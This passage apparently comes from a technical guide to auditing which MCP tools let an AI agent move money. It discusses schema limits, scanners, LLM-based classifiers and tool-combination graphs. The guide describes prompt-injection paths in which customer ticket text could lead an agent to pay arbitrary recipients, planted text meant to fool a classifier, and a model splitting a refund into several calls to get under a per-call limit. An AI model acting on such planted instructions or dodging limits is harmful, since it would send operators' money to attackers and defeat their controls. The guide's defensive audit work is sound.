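    "payment": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "amount": {
          "type": "integer",
          "maximum": 20000,
          "description": "Amount in cents"
        },
        "to": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["amount", "to"]
    }
  }
}
```

The name doesn't mention money, and the top level of the schema has only two arguments, `action` and `payments`. The amount and the recipient are in a separate definition, included through `$ref`. A program that reads only the top level would miss both, so `flatten` has to follow references and look inside nested objects and arrays.

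The `action` argument packs three operations into one tool. Because it has an `enum`, the auditor can read the list and treat each value as a tool name. If `action` were free text, the schema wouldn't show what the tool can do, and the auditor would have to assume it can move money until someone has read the code. Even with the list, the schema doesn't tie the arguments to the actions, so the auditor has to count the whole tool as a payout tool. An agent that needs only `status` still gets a schema that accepts `payout`. tianpan.co describes the same problem in an `email` tool whose `action` argument selects what it does.

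The amount has a maximum of 20,000 cents, or $200. But `payments` is a list without `maxItems`, the keyword that limits its length, so one call could contain 1,000 payments of $200 each, or $200,000 in total. A similar problem arises if a tool takes a `unit_price` and a `quantity`. With maximums of 100 and 50, one call can spend 5,000, though neither limit looks alarming. JSON Schema has no keyword that limits the product of two arguments. The PyPI page for *munio*, a scanner and runtime guard for tool calls, describes a separate rule of the form `cost * quantity <= budget`. If a value is missing, the guard computes the product at the ends of the permitted ranges to check whether that value could break the rule. An auditor can do the same calculation by hand.

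The Model Context Protocol adopted the full JSON Schema vocabulary for tools on May 18, 2026, according to pueding's *MCP SEP-2106*. Schema authors can now use `anyOf` and `oneOf` to accept several forms of an argument, `allOf` to impose several conditions at once, and `if` and `then` to make one argument's rules depend on another. This could make `manage_orders` easier to audit, for example if its author permitted the `payments` list only when `action` is `refund` or `payout`. It also makes limits easier to misread. A value must satisfy every condition under `allOf`, so the tightest limit applies, but it needs to satisfy only one under `anyOf`, so the loosest applies. If an amount can be either a number up to 200 or any text, a call can send `"5000"` as text, and the server may well convert it to a number.

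Tools with free-form arguments are even harder to assess. A tool such as `query_database` with a single `sql` argument contains no payment words, amounts or recipients. But if its database account has write access, the model could replace a supplier's bank account number, and the shop's next scheduled payout would go to the wrong person. A tool that fetches any URL could call a payment service if the server attaches the shop's credentials to its requests, and a tool that runs commands could do the same if the credentials are on the same machine.

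Stein's classification prompt gives Desktop Commander, a server that runs arbitrary shell commands, as an example of a server with no payment function. That is reasonable for a study that counts payment servers, but an auditor who wants to know what an agent could do needs a separate "open-ended" flag for such servers. The pseudocode sets this flag for arguments such as `sql` and `command`, but not for `query`. In `search_tickets`, `query` is a search phrase, but it could well be SQL in another tool, so the auditor should also search argument descriptions for "SQL".

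JSON Schema permits arguments that a schema doesn't mention unless the author sets `additionalProperties` to `false`, and the shop's `create_payout` leaves it unset. A call could add `"instant": true`, although only the code shows whether the server would act on it. Flagging every schema that leaves the keyword unset would probably produce a long list. The PyPI page for another scanner, *mcp-triage*, describes a narrower check for objects that explicitly set `additionalProperties` to `true`, including those inside nested properties and alternatives.

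### Limits that nobody enforces

A schema states which calls are acceptable, but some program has to check each call against it. The model might exceed a limit by mistake or because of a planted instruction, and the host may not check for this. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) installed four popular hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and compared each model's output with the call that the host then made. They repeated every experiment five times for each combination of host and model. The hosts passed on the model's chosen tool and arguments without checking them independently. A host would even call a tool that no longer existed on the server and remained only in the conversation history.

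These experiments did not focus on numeric limits, and the hosts may have improved since. By default, the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but all four had an auto-run mode that skips this step. Still, an auditor shouldn't count on the host to stop a $5,000 refund.

Some model providers enforce part of the schema while the model writes its request. According to tianpan.co, the structured-output interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic prevent the model from choosing a value outside an `enum`. That helps only if the host uses such an interface. The post still recommends treating the model as an untrusted client and checking every value again on the server.

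The server therefore has to enforce the limit. The protocol requires servers to validate inputs, and Model Context Protocol (2025) lists an out-of-range value as an example of an input validation error. The server reports this error in the tool's result so that the model can correct the value and try again. This works well when the value was a mistake, but a model that fails to refund $1,000 because of a $200 limit could make five $200 refunds instead, since `maximum` applies to each call separately.

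The auditor can often tell from the source code whether the server enforces the schema's limits. Many developers define a tool's arguments once, using a library that both generates the schema and checks incoming calls. In that case the server probably enforces any limit in the schema. If someone wrote the schema by hand, the auditor has to find where the code validates the amount. Without access to the code, it is safer to assume the limit doesn't exist. A single call for $200.01 in the payment provider's test mode could show whether the server enforces the limit, though this is no longer static analysis.

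### Keyword rules in mcp-sec-audit

Many scanners search text with keywords and regular expressions, without examining the schema's structure. This method is fast and easy to extend. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes one such scanner, mcp-sec-audit.

Its rules are in a rulebook, a text file in the TOML configuration format. The rulebook defines families of capabilities, such as running commands or writing files. Each family has a list of keywords and patterns that indicate it and a weight for its severity. In Python code, for example, `subprocess.run` indicates that a server runs commands, and `open(..., 'w')` indicates that it writes files. The scanner applies the rules to Python source code and to the JSON metadata that contains the tool descriptions. It assigns a confidence to each capability it finds and computes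 a total risk score as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c} w_c \, p_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of capability $c$ and $p_c$ is the scanner's confidence that the server has it. The scanner converts the score into a low, medium, high or critical risk level and recommends precautions, such as giving the server read-only access to files.

Huang and colleagues first tried the scanner on a malicious tool they had written, which could run commands, use files and access the network. The scanner found all three capabilities in under two seconds, with confidences between 0.65 and 0.85, and gave the tool a medium score of 42.5 out of 100.

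A larger test used MCPTox, a benchmark of tool poisoning attacks (malicious instructions hidden in a tool's metadata) built on 45 real servers. The scanner flagged 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. The paper also claims a "100% detection rate", but this excludes the 124 samples with no explicit signs of a capability in their metadata. The scanner works by finding such signs, so a perfect result on samples that contain them shows little more than that the matching works. The 74.7% is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the scanner flags harmless tools.

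In this test, the scanner rated 92.3% of the attack samples as low risk and the rest as medium, with a highest score of 49.05. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could automatically reject new code when the scanner rates it critical, but that rule would have rejected none of these samples. A weighted sum can be low even when a server has one very dangerous capability, so an auditor should also look at the individual findings.

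The last test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the scanner has rules for JavaScript but can't yet analyze the code. This is a serious gap for payments, since Stripe distributes its server as a JavaScript package on npm. When the scanner instead ran the servers in a sandbox and watched their behavior, it flagged all nine. However, five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, despite having different flaws. The score may partly reflect something they share, such as how a JavaScript server starts. The test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox flags everything.

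The scanner reported 663 capabilities in the MCPTox samples, in nine categories:

| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| Writing files | 179 |
| Hijacking the sequence of tool calls | 136 |
| Prompt injection | 87 |
| Overriding parameters | 60 |
| Outbound network access | 47 |
| Running commands | 46 |
| Reading files | 43 |
| Inbound network access | 41 |
| Reading environment variables | 24 |

None of these categories concerns payments. One of the paper's own examples is a server called `financial-tools`, and the resulting warning is that it can read files. If the shop's `create_payout` were written in Python, the scanner would probably report outbound network access, as it would for a tool that looks up the weather. The rulebook may contain other families that matched nothing in the benchmark, so anyone who wants to use the scanner on payment tools should open `rules/keywords.toml` and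 check. If there is no payment family, one could add a rule along these lines (the real file may use a different layout):

```toml
[payment_execution]
weight = 40
keywords = ["payout", "refund", "transfer", "withdraw"]
```

With a confidence of 0.8, a match would add 32 points to the score. This rule would find both `create_refund` and `create_payout`, but it would also match the description "This tool cannot issue refunds" if the scanner accepts partial words. More importantly, the main problem with `create_payout` is that it lacks limits, and keyword rules only detect text that is present. A search for `maximum` would find a match if any argument in the file had a limit, even if the payout amount did not. A program has to parse the schema to establish that a particular argument has no limit.

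Some scanners check how tightly a tool's arguments are constrained. Glama's catalogue entry for *agent_tool_risk_audit*, a third-party checker, describes rules for missing constraints, dangerous default values and text arguments that accept any path, command or URL. The checker would probably flag the amount in `create_payout`, but it might also flag the `query` in `search_tickets`, which is an unrestricted string too. Its published rules don't include one for payments, and the categories on munio's page don't mention payments either. An auditor who uses these scanners still has to work out which arguments hold a search phrase and which hold a bank account.

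Keyword rules also produce many false alarms. The security site AppSec Santa ran a pattern scanner on 433 tools from 33 servers, and only 6 of the 27 flags it raised were genuine concerns. Most of the others were for ordinary instructions in tool descriptions or functions that the server was supposed to have. Flags on intended functions can still be useful in a payment audit, because the auditor wants to know about tools like the shop's `create_payout` even if they are supposed to send money.

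## Classifying tools with a language model

A keyword rule can't distinguish a tool that issues refunds from one described as never issuing them. A language model usually can, because it reads the name, description and schema together. Stein used this method on 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, in a project that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the Bank of England. The aim was to track what developers are building for agents, so labeling each tool had to be cheap, and an occasional wrong label did little harm. An auditor checking one agent with five tools can spend more on each tool but needs every label to be right, so some parts of the method suit an audit better than others.

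### From documentation to labels

Stein started with 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub, the Smithery registry (a public catalogue of MCP servers) and two curated lists. He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to determine from each project's README whether it was an MCP server, and to extract the name and description of every tool. Removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars and servers with no clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers.

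The classification prompts have a field for the input schema, but the README step returns only names and descriptions, so the model probably classified many of the tools without a full schema. An auditor who has the server's `tools/list` response can give a model better evidence, because the response includes the input schemas.

The first label, direct impact, has three values. Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools analyze it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent. The prompt's examples include `get_database_records` for perception, `calculate_statistics` for reasoning and `execute_trade` for action. In the shop, `get_order` and `search_tickets` would be perception tools and the other three would be action tools. The label separates reading from acting, but it puts a payment link and a payout in the same class. The finer subcategories don't help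 much, since `execute_trade` shares one with calendar and social media tools.

The generality label applies to the whole server. A narrow-purpose server works in a constrained environment, such as one company's API, while a general-purpose server works in an open one, such as the web or a computer's file system. The shop's server is narrow-purpose, but that doesn't rule out payouts, because a server for an API that sends payouts is also narrow-purpose.

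The third label concerns the stakes of the work a tool supports. It relies on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,796 work tasks. They don't all fit in the model's context window, so the model narrows them down in three steps. It picks one of 12 broad categories, then one of about 33 clusters within that category, then one of about 47 tasks within that cluster. The model therefore considers about 92 options instead of 18,796. However, a wrong choice in the first step rules out the right task.

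Stein measures the stakes of each task's occupation with an O\*NET survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treats scores of 50 to 75 out of 100 as medium stakes and higher scores as high stakes.

The score therefore describes a job, though the tool may do only a small part of it. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions. A tool that displays a company's accounts could match a financial manager's task and score high, while `create_refund` could match a customer service task and score lower. This imprecision is tolerable in a survey of the whole economy, but an auditor would learn little about one agent from its tools' scores.

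### The payment autonomy level

A separate prompt covers payments and also runs on whole servers. The model first writes notes on what the server does and doesn't do. It then describes the server's environment, labels its generality, lists the payment data in the tools' parameters, and assigns a payment autonomy level from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the server can do | Shop tool that fits |
|---|---|---|
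| 0 | Nothing related to payments | `search_tickets` |
| 1 | Show information about payments, such as invoices or payment history | `get_order` |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link without executing the payment | `create_payment_link` |
| 3 | Execute payments through a third party, such as Stripe or PayPal | `create_refund`, `create_payout` |
| 4 | Execute payments directly with full control, as in a blockchain transaction | None |

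The order of the steps matters because a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the model lists the payment fields first, it can use that list when it chooses the level. The list doesn't prove how the model chose the level, but a reviewer can compare it with the schema and catch errors such as a `recipient_address` field that doesn't exist.

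One worked example in the prompt is `base-mcp`, a server for the Base blockchain. Three of its tools look up balances, transactions and fees, and the other three send cryptocurrency, deploy contracts and call contracts. The server's required inputs include the wallet's private key. The prompt's sample answer assigns level 4 and notes that the signing key is "already there" and that `send_transaction` needs no external approval. Half of the tools only read data, so the most powerful tool evidently determines the level.

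The remark about approval goes beyond the evidence, since a server's documentation doesn't show whether the host requires human approval. Despite its name, the payment autonomy level describes what a server lets an agent do, not how autonomously the agent does it.

Another example covers a collection of servers whose documentation describes no tools. The model answer gives it level 0 with the note "no data - assuming not for payments". This keeps guesses out of a count of payment servers, but it is the wrong default for an audit because the auditor would classify an undocumented payout tool as harmless. Any adapted version of the prompt should include "unknown" as a possible answer. Desktop Commander also gets level 0, although it can run any command.

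In the shop, `create_refund` and `create_payout` are both at level 3 because both execute payments through the shop's payment provider. The scale does not reflect that only the payout tool lets the agent choose the recipient. The difference between levels 3 and 4 doesn't capture this either, because it depends on who processes the payment. A blockchain tool that could pay only three fixed addresses would presumably still be at level 4, one level above a payout tool that can pay anyone.

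The scale is even less informative if the auditor applies it to whole servers, as its designers did. The shop's server is at level 3 and would stay there without `create_payout`, because it would still have `create_refund`. The most important improvement the shop could make therefore wouldn't change the server's level.

It is easy to repair both problems by asking about each tool separately and adding a question about the recipient. For the shop, the answers might look like this:

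```json
[
  {
    "tool": "create_refund",
    "payment_fields": ["charge_id", "amount"],
    "recipient": "whoever paid the charge",
    "level": 3
  },
  {
    "tool": "create_payout",
    "payment_fields": ["amount", "currency", "destination"],
    "recipient": "chosen by the agent",
    "level": 3
  }
]
```

### What the counts show about payments

The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The institute's figure of over 1,200 was for January 2026, and the extra month probably explains most of the gap. The caption on the study's chart refers to servers with "any tools for payments", so the 1,578 may include some at levels 1 and 2.

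The number of payment servers grew by a factor of about 34, and the number of public tools of all kinds grew by a factor of about 36 over roughly the same period, from 4,888 to 177,436. The comparison is rough because one series counts servers and the other counts tools, but payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall. The change in the mix is more worrying, as Stein found a concentration in cryptocurrency tools that directly execute potentially irreversible payments.

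Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Browser automation and other tools for controlling a computer drove most of this growth, so it isn't evidence that agents are paying for more things. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools published.

High-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the overall relation between stakes and tools would predict. However, Stein's fitted curve for this relation explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, which means many occupations are far from the curve.

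Downloads are a weak measure of use. The study could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures from npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. Those figures count installations, and they leave out remote servers and cached copies. Each download of a server also counts once for every tool on it. Installing the shop's server would add one download each to `create_payout` and `create_refund`, even if agents never called the first and issued 10,000 refunds with the second. Because 13 servers account for 79.3% of npm downloads, one wrong label on a popular server could also noticeably change the shares.

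Blockchain records come closer to actual use, because they are public and show completed payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. They were worth $639,049 in total, or about 5 cents each. The paper also found 605 wallets linked to registered agents that publish MCP services. Of these, 445 were active, with 87,359 successful transactions in total. A transaction from a linked wallet may not have come from a tool call, and cards and bank transfers don't appear on a blockchain. Still, 445 active wallets is a small number compared with the well over a thousand payment servers that developers had published.

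### Human agreement and kappa

To check the model's labels, 14 people with master's degrees or PhDs in machine learning each labeled a sample of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Payment autonomy level | 83% | 0.42 |
| Direct impact | 81% | 0.7 |
| Task domain, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Task domain, by tool | 74% | 0.57 |
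| Generality | 72% | 0.3 |

The payment level has the highest percentage, but its kappa is well below the one for direct impact. Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random with the same overall label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

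Chance agreement is high when one label is very common. Suppose two reviewers each put 82 of 100 servers at level 0 and 18 at level 3. Random labels with those frequencies would match on $0.82^2 + 0.18^2$, or about 70%, of the servers. If the reviewers actually match on 83%, kappa is

$$\frac{0.83 - 0.705}{1 - 0.705} \approx 0.42$$

which is the value for the payment level. (The frequencies are invented, and the sample in the study may have had a different mix.) A lazy reviewer who wrote 0 on every server would match the other on 82%, almost as often, without finding a single payment server.

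The direct impact labels are spread more evenly. About 51% of the tools are for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action, so chance agreement is only about 40%. An agreement of 81% then gives a kappa of about 0.68, close to the reported 0.7. A widely used convention treats kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, so agreement on the payment level only just counts as moderate.

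The study is not entirely clear about whose agreement the kappa values measure. The percentages compare the human validators with the model, but the study in places describes kappa as agreement among the validators. If so, 0.42 means that six qualified validators with the same information often disagreed about a server's payment level. No model could then match all of them, and the documentation or the definitions of the levels would be partly at fault.

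This kind of kappa also treats all disagreements alike. Confusing levels 3 and 4 hardly matters, because an auditor would look closely at the server either way, but a level 4 server put at level 0 could go unreviewed. The two summary figures don't show how often level 4 servers were put at level 0.

Small error rates can also distort the headline count. Roughly 18,000 of the servers were not in the payment group. If the model had wrongly labeled 2% of such non-payment servers as payment servers, it would have added about 360 false ones, more than a fifth of the 1,578. Missed payment servers would make the count too low. Such errors are too small to explain the growth, but the exact totals are less certain.

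### Models against keyword rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared a language model with keyword matching. Three people labeled 120 MCP tools by what each can do, such as read, delete, send or spend, using only the tool's name, description and input schema. A tool could have several labels, and the sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. Four automatic methods then labeled the same tools.

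| Method | Main action matches | All labels match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, with written definitions | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin scope | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 45.8% | 43.3% |

Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model matched the main action for 90.0% of tools and the complete set of labels for 69.0%, so the advantage doesn't come from those 20.

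Keyword matching is fairly good at finding a tool's main action, which is usually the verb in its name. It is much worse at finding the complete set of labels, which matters more for payments because a payout may be only a secondary action, as in `manage_orders`. A language model should also do better on `accept_dispute` and `transfer_call`, whose names mislead a keyword search.

However, the model was inconsistent on hard cases. Yan had it classify 10 difficult tools and 10 clear ones 10 times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but 5 of the difficult ones got different action labels in different runs. A keyword rule always gives the same tool the same label, though that label may be wrong.

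Yan also simulated a rule that blocks every tool in a category, such as all tools that spend money. Using the model's labels, the rule allowed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. These rates cover all the action categories, and the rates for spending alone could be higher or lower. The model's reported confidence fell below the threshold for only 3 of the 120 tools. Sending those tools to a human reduced the share wrongly allowed only to 11%, because most of the model's mistakes were above the threshold.

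This test included no attempts to fool the classifier. The author of a malicious server could add a sentence to a tool's description, which the model reads, telling any reviewer to classify the tool as read-only. Such a sentence has no effect on a keyword search, but the author can evade that search by avoiding its keywords. The classifier's prompt should mark the tool definition as untrusted data, and the classifier should have no tools, so that a planted instruction can do no more than produce a wrong label.

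Code can reliably check whether `amount` has a `maximum`, whereas a model could overlook the missing keyword in a long schema or mistake a limit on one argument for a limit on another. It therefore makes sense to check limits and required arguments with code, and to use a model to determine what the tool does and who receives the money. If a keyword search and the model disagree about whether a tool moves money, the auditor can assume that it does until someone has read the tool's code. The auditor can also run the model several times on each tool, which takes little compute for a single agent, and have a person review any tool whose label changes between runs.

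### Classifiers that rate risk more broadly

Other recent classifiers estimate how dangerous a tool is in general. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates 6,108 tools by operational risk, from level 1 (read-only tools without sensitive access) to level 5 (large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy). Level 4 includes irreversible actions, so `create_payout` would probably go there.

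Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) rated each tool from its name and description, without the schema. They agreed unanimously on about 72% of the tools, and those ratings stood. Li and colleagues used the median when the ratings spanned two adjacent levels, and reviewed wider disagreements themselves.

A human expert's ratings give the labels weaker support. The expert, who had not seen the labels, rated a random sample of 150 tools and chose the same level for 60.0% of them and a level at most one away for 77.3%. The weighted kappa was 0.362. In this version of kappa, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one, so the low value doesn't come from treating near misses as complete failures. One expert isn't the final authority on risk, but the result shows that an auditor who gets the same answer from three models can't assume a person would agree.

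The larger disagreements mostly involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, and the expert usually rated these tools as riskier than the models did. The models also disagreed with each other more often when descriptions were vague. They were unanimous on 84.4% of the tools in a dataset with standardized, API-style descriptions, but on only 45.7% in one with more abstract descriptions. If a finance tool has a vague description, it is therefore safer to raise the model's rating by one level or to get a better description before rating the tool.

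SpellSmith, built by Shi and colleagues, classifies tools from their definitions alone. It asks a language model three questions about each tool: whether it has a high-risk capability, which parameters might carry a user's input into that capability, and which known types of software weakness could result. It doesn't claim that an attack would succeed, which is sensible because it never sees the code. The high-risk capabilities it looks for include file access, running commands and handling credentials, but not payments. A tool such as `create_payout` can be dangerous even when it works as intended, and questions about software weaknesses aren't designed to find that kind of danger.

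MCPSec, the system in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), estimates whether a tool could bring an attacker's text into the agent's context. Human evaluators found a plausible outside source of such text for 96.5% of the 143 tools it flagged, and they agreed with 83.6% of its risk ratings on average. On the 97 tools that an AI agent given the same metadata also flagged, MCPSec's ratings matched the evaluators' 86.6% of the time and the agent's 77.3%. These figures cover only flagged tools, so they don't measure how many vulnerable tools MCPSec missed.

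The model's ratings differed from the evaluators' more often for tools that only write, because the evaluators saw no way for such tools to return an attacker's text. By that standard, `search_tickets` is the shop's risky tool, since customers write the tickets it returns, while `create_payout` might get a low rating.

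## Finding risk in combinations of tools

So far the audit has checked each tool separately. `search_tickets` returns text written by strangers, and `create_payout` can send money to anyone. An agent with both can read a customer's message and then pay an account named in it, which neither tool allows alone. A reviewer who approved the two tools on different days, or on different servers, might never notice this risk.

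The best-known dangerous combination is what the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A Model Context Protocol blog post explains that an attacker who controls one piece of text can trick an agent with all three into reading private data and sending it out. To steal money, an attacker needs an agent with only two capabilities: reading untrusted text and making payments. The agent doesn't have to find a secret first, because the server already holds the shop's credentials.

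*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol's specification defines no isolation between servers. All results go into the same context window without a record of where they came from, so a reply from one server can influence a call to another. This is partly deliberate, because agents sometimes need to combine servers, for example to read a configuration file with one and query a database with another.

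Combinations of tools can also do harm without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines agents that follow harmless instructions with ordinary tools, but combine the results to infer sensitive information about the user that no single result reveals.

### Tools as a graph

An auditor can search for risky combinations by treating the agent's tools as nodes in a directed graph. An edge runs from one tool to another if the output of the first could fill an argument of the second, and the auditor labels the edge with that argument.

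```
for each ordered pair of tools (a, b):
    for each argument x of b:
        if the output of a could fill x:
            add edge a -> b, labeled x

for each tool s marked "untrusted text":
    for each tool m marked "moves money":
        report every path from s to m that repeats no tool
```

Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, argues that a proper review has to consider every possible combination of tools. Five tools have only 32 subsets, but 30 tools have more than a billion. A path search is manageable because it follows the edges instead of listing subsets. Adding a tool can create new paths but never removes one, so the auditor should repeat the search whenever someone connects another server.

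The money marks come from the schema checks and the classifier. For untrusted text, `openWorldHint` is a starting point, and the Model Context Protocol blog recommends regarding anything a tool treats as external as a possible source. Checking individual output fields also helps. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, MCPSec found 94 of 95 tools that the researchers had confirmed as open to prompt injection, while an AI agent with the same metadata found 81. Most of the agent's misses were in workplace services such as GitHub, where it classified whole operations, such as fetching a user profile, as trusted. MCPSec traced the fields separately and identified profile biographies as text written by other users. The shop's `get_order` also needs a field-by-field check. It reads the shop's own database, but an order may include a delivery note written by a customer.

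### The shop's paths

Three paths lead from `search_tickets` to a tool that sends money out:

| Path | What a customer's text could supply | Who could receive money |
|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` → `create_payout` | Amount, currency, destination | Anyone |
| `search_tickets` → `create_refund` | Charge ID, amount | Whoever paid that charge |
| `search_tickets` → `get_order` → `create_refund` | Order number, amount | Whoever paid for that order |

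The path to `create_payout` is by far the most dangerous, because text from a ticket can fill the free-text `destination` field. The refund paths are also a risk, but a refund can only go back to an existing charge, so someone who has never bought anything can't collect one. `create_payment_link` is also reachable from `search_tickets`, but it only brings money in.

Text can also influence a call without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose the shop had a `withdraw_all` tool that took no arguments and always paid the same account. The tool would have no incoming edges, but an instruction in a ticket could still lead the model to call it. A cautious auditor therefore assumes that untrusted text can trigger any money tool in the session. On that assumption, any agent with both kinds of marked node has a problem, and the auditor can establish this without searching the graph. The labeled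 edges are still useful because they show whether a stranger could also choose the recipient.

A graph of pairs is poorly suited to payments that need values from two places. A tool might require an account number from one server and an approval code from another, so neither server is enough by itself. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen with as few as three capabilities and that a graph whose edges join only pairs can't represent it. The paper concludes that checking components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. An auditor can err on the safe side by drawing an edge whenever one tool's output could fill even one of another tool's arguments. This overstates what each server can do alone, but it doesn't hide the combination.

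### Why many edges are false

If the shop's order and charge IDs are strings, each of the five tools accepts at least one string and returns, or might return, some text. Matching by type alone would then connect all 20 ordered pairs of tools. One edge would run from the URL of a payment link to the `order_id` of `get_order`, which is technically possible but makes no sense.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to remove such edges. The system first keeps pairs of functions where the output type of one matches the input type of the other, one type contains the other, or the output can be converted to the input type. The model then reads the descriptions and parameter names and decides whether the output is a plausible input.

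Lin and colleagues tested this on four agents they built from real tools, such as WhatsApp, GitHub and MySQL, which produced graphs with 107 nodes in total. The system found 301 of the 321 true edges and added 11 false ones, for a precision of 96.5% and a recall of 93.8%. Only about one in nine of the roughly 2,900 ordered pairs of nodes within the graphs was a true edge, so a graph could become much more cluttered if every tool accepted and returned plain strings.

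The 20 missed edges are more worrying for a payment audit than the 11 false ones, because one missing edge could hide the only route to a payout tool. Most misses involved implicit dependencies or unusual data formats. It therefore seems sensible to let a model filter edges between ordinary tools but keep every type-compatible edge into a tool that moves money.

To test whether the paths mattered in practice, Lin and colleagues hand-labeled 60 functions that return user information and 24 that send data to third parties. They found 608 paths between the two groups and wrote prompts to steer an agent along each one. About 94% of the 3,035 prompts succeeded. On 347 of the paths (57%), the agent sent out data that the user had not asked it to send and the task did not require. Because the prompts were designed to trigger the paths, the results show that most paths in the graph are usable, but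 not how often ordinary users would trigger them.

Missing output schemas cause a different kind of false edge. The definition of `create_refund` doesn't show whether it returns the word "success" or the customer's whole record. Under the same uncertainty, MCPSec flagged 143 of 177 tools. When evaluators read the source code, they judged 35 of its 143 attack scenarios implausible and another 3 only partly plausible. In 24 of those 38 cases, the tool reduced outside content to something like an ID, a count or a status code, which leaves little room for an instruction. The high recall is less impressive than it looks, because flagging all 177 tools would have found all 95 confirmed cases. The researchers couldn't safely test every tool, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

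Analyzing a server's source code can answer some of these questions. MCP-BiFlow, the system in *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), traces data through the code in two directions, from a request to sensitive operations and from outside sources to the tool's output. This analysis could confirm that `search_tickets` returns customers' text unchanged. It can't trace the next step, in which the model decides what to copy into `create_payout`, so the edge between the two tools remains an assumption.

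### Combinations across public servers

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers for those that could be combined to steal data. A language model read all of a server's tool definitions together and labeled the tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send text to the outside. Its labels had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0% against the majority view of three reviewers.

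This static step flagged 5,666 tools, and running them confirmed 1,062. The unconfirmed tools aren't necessarily false alarms, because about 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, and others needed complex setups or didn't run reliably.

The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, but only two of those servers offered all three capabilities. Reviewing each server separately would therefore miss the combinations that users can create by connecting two or three servers. Zhao and colleagues built ten such combinations, nine of them across servers. In tests with planted instructions, private data leaked in 36 of 100 trials, and at least once for nine of the ten combinations. In a separate test of one combination, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A path in the graph therefore shows that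 a leak is possible, but its likelihood depends on factors that aren't in the tool definitions, such as which model is used.

The three labels also don't suit payments well. A tool counts as a way out only if it can send arbitrary text, so `create_payout` might get no label. An auditor who uses the method should add a label for tools that move money.

Some scanners already automate this kind of search. In July 2025, Invariant Labs added toxic flow analysis to its MCP-scan tool. The analysis builds a graph of possible tool sequences and records each tool's trust level, its sensitivity and whether it could leak data. Snyk, the parent company, uses classifiers to label tools as destructive, sensitive or public. According to PyPI, the scanner munio has a `compose` command that searches saved schemas for attack chains across servers, so an audit can use it without running any servers. All three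 descriptions come from the vendors and give no accuracy figures. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new techniques, calls the approach promising but still at an early stage.

### Browsers, shells and other general-purpose tools

Like the command and SQL tools described earlier, a browser tool can move money even though its schema doesn't mention payments, for example by filling in a bank's transfer form. In the MCPSec study, the `click` tool of the Chrome DevTools server was a poor source of untrusted text because it returned only confirmations and error messages, but it could still press a button labeled "Pay".

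Such tools can also fill several roles at once. Zhao and colleagues found two tools with all three capabilities, including `execute-command`, which runs any command it receives. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstrated attack that combined a calendar server with a code execution tool, and identifies the code execution tool as essential to it. It makes no difference whether that tool comes from a server or is built into the host.

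In the graph, the auditor should mark a general-purpose tool as able to bring in untrusted text, read private data and move money, and connect it to every other tool in both directions. The "open-ended" flag and Stein's generality label help find such tools. Browser tools need extra care because often one tool opens a page, another types and a third clicks. Their arguments look trivial, but together the tools can complete a purchase.

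Suppose the shop disconnects `create_payout`, but the agent's host has a built-in shell. The path from `search_tickets` to the shell remains, even though a scan for payment tools would find only `create_refund` and the agent would look much safer. Whether that path can be used to move money depends on the keys stored on the machine, the accounts the browser is logged in to and the addresses the network allows, none of which appear in a tool definition. The auditor should report the agent's payment access as unknown until someone has checked the machine.

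### Permissions spread over several agents

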